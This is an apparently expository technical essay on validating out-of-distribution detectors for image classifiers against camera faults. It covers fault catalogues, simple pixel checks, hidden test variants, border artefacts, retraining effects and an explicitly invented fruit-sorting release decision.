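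The loss of availability can outweigh the benefit of a detector. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) added three monitors, one at a time, to a small network that recognises traffic signs. On ordinary signs, the network scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor, where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. The network was simple and the monitors raised many false alarms, so better detectors should reduce availability less. Atif describes a similar trade-off in a doctoral thesis. A component that detects camera failures made traffic-sign recognition more accurate but left the system without an answer part of the time.

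### Matching the tests to camera faults

Bitterwolf and colleagues consider detector failures on black, white and grey images worrying because a broken or covered camera could produce such images. This is plausible, but they did not test frames from faulty cameras.

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, give a more systematic account of how a vehicle camera's lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor can fail, and how each failure affects the image. A broken shutter, diaphragm or iris can make the image anything from entirely black to entirely white. Sensor faults can cause dead pixels or bands of parallel lines.

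The table matches the unit tests to faults they resemble. Only the first two matches come directly from this catalogue, and the others are looser.

| Unit test | Possible fault | How a real frame may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Covered lens, or a shutter or iris stuck closed | Contains sensor noise and stray light |
| White | Overexposure, or a shutter or iris stuck open | Dark objects may remain visible |
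| Shades of grey | Ice or heavy condensation on the lens | Brightness is probably uneven |
| Horizontal or vertical stripes | Severe readout error | Ordinary banding leaves the scene visible |
| Pixel noise | Corrupted signal or failed noise reduction | Failed noise reduction leaves the scene visible |
| Shuffled pixels | Image data stored in the wrong order | Whole rows or blocks probably move together |
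| Smooth noise and blobs | No obvious single fault | – |

A dead sensor might produce a black frame, but a camera with an electrical fault may also send nothing. An OOD detector can only check images it receives, so the system needs a separate alarm for missing frames.

The stripe tests are the easiest to misread because they contain nothing but stripes, whereas banding in the catalogue means faint dark lines over an otherwise normal picture. When Ceccarelli and Secci added banding to street photographs, six object detectors still found cars almost as well as before. Average precision, a standard accuracy measure for object detectors, fell from 88% to 84% in the worst case. Rejecting every banded frame would therefore discard many useful ones. A simulated failure of the colour filter also left the cars visible, but it reduced average precision to below 10% for most of the detectors, so rejecting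 those frames would make sense. An operator has to measure the classifier's accuracy under each partial fault before deciding which frames to reject.

Ceccarelli and Secci also put 17 simulated faults into the camera of a simulated self-driving car. Some trips on straight roads ended successfully even with an entirely black image, because the car drove straight ahead and met no obstacle. A system that has run for months without an accident may have been lucky in the same way.

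All these faults were simulated, and Ceccarelli and Secci measured object detection and driving, not OOD detection. Ferreira and colleagues did test monitors that look for OOD images. They count black images and images with shifted pixels as severe sensor failures, but they simulated these faults too. Across 79 test sets covering five kinds of OOD data, they judged the monitors no more accurate than random ones. These results don't show how often a detector that fails the black test would accept frames from a broken camera.

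The frequency of each fault is also uncertain. Ceccarelli and Secci could not assign credible risk ratings because they lacked reference data, so an operator has to rely on maintenance records and stored images. If 10,000 stored frames contain no blank ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. This estimate assumes that faults affect frames independently, but a stuck shutter spoils hundreds of frames in a row, so counting days or separate incidents is more reliable.

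### Checking the pixels first

A few lines of code can catch blank images, which is one objection to testing a detector on them. The code calculates the standard deviation of the pixel values and rejects the image if the result is close to zero. This check is fast, easy to explain and independent of the neural network. Ceccarelli and Secci also note that entirely black or white images are easy to detect.

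The check works for all four flat tests as long as the program treats each colour channel separately. If it pools the channels, a plain red frame with values of 1, 0 and 0 has a standard deviation of 0.47 and looks like an image with strong contrast.

Nearly blank frames are harder. If a camera prints a white timestamp over 1% of a black frame, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.10$$

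A photograph taken in fog may have less contrast than the black frame, so a limit strict enough to catch the frame would also reject the photograph. Stray light causes a similar problem, since an otherwise empty frame that brightens evenly from 0 on one side to 0.2 on the other has a standard deviation of 0.06.

The pixel check also leaves the score unchanged. On the pretrained ConvNeXt-B, it would catch the blank images that the relative Mahalanobis distance accepts, but not the Rademacher noise, whose standard deviation is 0.5. Switching to RCos fixes both problems, so it is a better solution than the pixel check alone.

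Dario and colleagues combine both approaches. Before an image reaches their runway detector, one monitor measures its brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It flags the image if any of these is outside the usual range for the training images. After the network runs, a second monitor compares the network's internal values with those recorded for correct detections.

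Each additional check rejects some good images. If each of the four ranges leaves out 1% of the training images, up to 4% of ordinary images will fail at least one check. If the detector rejects another 5%, the total could reach 9%. A tester should therefore run the unit tests both on the detector alone, to find its weaknesses, and on the complete system, to see what an operator would experience.

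### Training on the published tests

The recipes for the 17 tests are public, so a developer can train a detector on the tests or write a rule for each one. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that detectors in general can overfit to a limited range of OOD data. They consider consistent improvements across many classes stronger evidence than a better average.

New parameters make such overfitting easier to spot. A tester can use 6, 9 or 13 stripes instead of the published numbers and choose blur widths between the published values. But a new random seed doesn't change black frames. And a network that has learned to reject horizontal and vertical stripes may well reject any number of them.

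A stricter check uses unpublished variants, such as diagonal stripes, stripes of uneven width, smooth gradients between two colours and black frames with a timestamp. Someone who isn't involved in tuning the detector should keep these images and report only pass or fail results until the release decision.

Training a detector on synthetic images is legitimate. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) describes a classifier that learns to find defective products from photographs of normal products to which an image editor has added defects. The classifier reaches an AUROC of 94.9% on clean images and 94.1% when capture conditions change. A developer can likewise train a detector on stripes or noise, as long as the release tests include other patterns.

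### Adding photographs from the site

The third objection, that stripes and noise represent very little of what a camera will see, is true, and adding more patterns would not change that. The tests are a minimum requirement, and an operator also needs photographs of unfamiliar objects from the place where the system will run. On a sorting line, these might show gloves, tools, packaging and an empty belt. Someone has to check these photographs for in-distribution objects, as was done for NINCO.

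The photographs should come from the same camera as the ID images, because the detector might otherwise separate the two sets by their borders, colours or resolution. For example, *OpenMIBOOD*, a group of medical benchmarks from 2025, includes a classifier that recognises surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. One of its OOD datasets consists of frames showing other instruments, taken from Cholec80, a set of 80 videos of the same type of operation. All but four of these videos have a pronounced black border around the picture.

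The researchers cropped the frames to a rectangle inside the border, explicitly to avoid an unintended covariate shift. A round picture that just fits into a square frame leaves 21% of the frame black, enough to influence many scores. If the ID images had no such border, a detector could reject the OOD frames because of their dark corners and get an excellent AUROC without detecting the instruments. A detector that gives black areas high scores would instead look worse than it is.

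Cropping out black borders makes the comparison of methods fairer, but a hospital whose endoscope produces them needs to keep them. It should then set the detector's threshold using ID images with the same borders. To measure the borders' effect, a tester can add them to a few hundred ID images and count how many more the detector rejects.

*OpenMIBOOD* also shows that real recordings include blank frames. Five videos of eye operations began with 43, 203, 130, 29 and 159 entirely black frames, and the researchers removed all 564, or 0.3% of the total. Removing them makes sense when testing whether a detector recognises unfamiliar instruments, but they would make an ideal unit test for a system that starts working as soon as the camera is switched on.

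### Why retraining requires new tests

A new version of a classifier can be as accurate as the old one and still make its detector fail, as the fine-tuned vision transformers with 0 and 16 failures showed. Changes in the training labels can also affect detection. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) studied this in *A noisy elephant in the room*, using 20 scoring methods and 396 classifiers. They trained three architectures on correct and partly incorrect labels, repeated each training run three times and saved two versions of the network from each run.

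One set of crowd workers' labels for CIFAR-10, 9% of them wrong, lowered the median AUROC by more than 5%. With the best network for each method, the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC fell from 96.1% to 87.9%, which moved it from first place to fifth. KNN fell only from 93.6% to 90.1% and took first place. A team that had chosen the Mahalanobis distance on a clean dataset would no longer have the best method after adding hastily labelled images.

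Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trace part of the decline to ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Many methods give these images scores similar to those of OOD images. For MSP, the median AUROC between the two groups was around 50%, no better than guessing. Wrong labels increase the number of misclassified ID images.

For almost all methods, the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy detected OOD images better than the one from the end of training. Switching checkpoints is therefore enough reason to repeat the tests, even if both come from the same training run.

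This study used digits, textures, food, satellite images and other photographs as OOD data, not the 17 synthetic patterns. It shows that a detector's performance can change considerably when the training data change, but not that wrong labels cause failures on black frames or stripes.

A new camera or new lighting can have a similar effect without any retraining. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* also evaluates detectors that compare each product with normal examples. They lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points of AUROC under two simple changes in how the images were captured. For some, the scores of all images shifted, which a new threshold for each condition could correct. Others became worse at separating normal from defective products within the same condition, which no threshold can correct. These detectors look for defects instead of unfamiliar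 classes, but telling these two problems apart is just as useful for OOD detection after a camera change.

### An illustrative release decision

This example and its figures are invented. A packing plant photographs 20,000 pieces of fruit during a 16-hour day, and a classifier sorts them into twelve varieties. Rejected fruit goes to a manual inspection table. At the usual threshold, about 1,000 good pieces go there each day, which the staff can handle.

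A camera fault typically goes unnoticed for ten minutes, during which the camera takes about 200 images. The plant can tolerate ten wrongly sorted items per fault, so the limit on false acceptances in the stripe test is 10/200, or 5%. The team allows no false acceptances for uniform frames and noise, because a persistent fault could produce nearly the same image 200 times.

The team sets the limits in advance and treats a result as borderline if its 95% interval includes the limit.

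| Test that can block the release | Requirement | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform frames at all 256 grey levels | None accepted | 0 of 256 | Pass |
| Three kinds of pixel noise | None accepted | 0 of 1,200 | Pass |
| Horizontal stripes | At most 5% accepted | 17 of 400 (2.7% to 6.7%) | Borderline |
| Leaves, twigs and packaging from the line | At most 20% accepted | 84 of 600 (11.5% to 17.0%) | Pass |
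| New photographs of fruit | At least 94% accepted | 1,904 of 2,000 (94.2% to 96.1%) | Pass |

Failing the other unit tests does not block the release, because they don't resemble any known fault of this camera. For example, the sensor reads the image row by row, so the team considers vertical stripes unlikely. The team still reports these results and investigates any FPR above 50%.

An engineer who did not help tune the detector and the line manager, who knows the consequences of a sorting error, review the borderline result. They can ask for more evidence but cannot raise the limit. They find that all 17 accepted images have four broad stripes. About 67 of the 400 images have four stripes, so the FPR for this group is roughly 25%. The reviewers then need to determine whether a loose cable could produce such a pattern.

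The engineer loosens the cable 120 times and saves one frame each time. The detector rejects all 120, so the upper end of the interval is 3.1%, below the limit. The reviewers approve the release and record the broad stripes as a known weakness. If the detector had accepted several of the real frames, the reviewers would have sent it back to the developers, whatever the result on the synthetic images.

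The line stops after 20 rejections in a row, which takes about a minute. One rejected image is usually an odd piece of fruit, but a long run suggests a fault or an unfamiliar delivery. Similarly, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures* that classifying several consecutive frames together was much more robust to 13 kinds of simulated camera failure than classifying a single frame.

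The release document also specifies when to repeat the tests:

- After retraining, fine-tuning or switching to another saved version of the network, the team refits the scoring method, sets a new threshold and runs every test.
- After a change of camera, lens or lighting, it first collects new photographs of fruit and of unfamiliar objects. If a new threshold is not enough to pass, the detector needs a different scoring method or the classifier needs retraining.
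- After an update to the software that loads or resizes images, it runs every test again, even if the network is unchanged.
- If only the threshold changes, it can reuse the stored scores and count the accepted images again.
- Every week, it scores 200 new photographs of fruit to check that the detector still accepts about 95%.
- After a real fault, it saves the affected frames and adds them to the tests for the next release.
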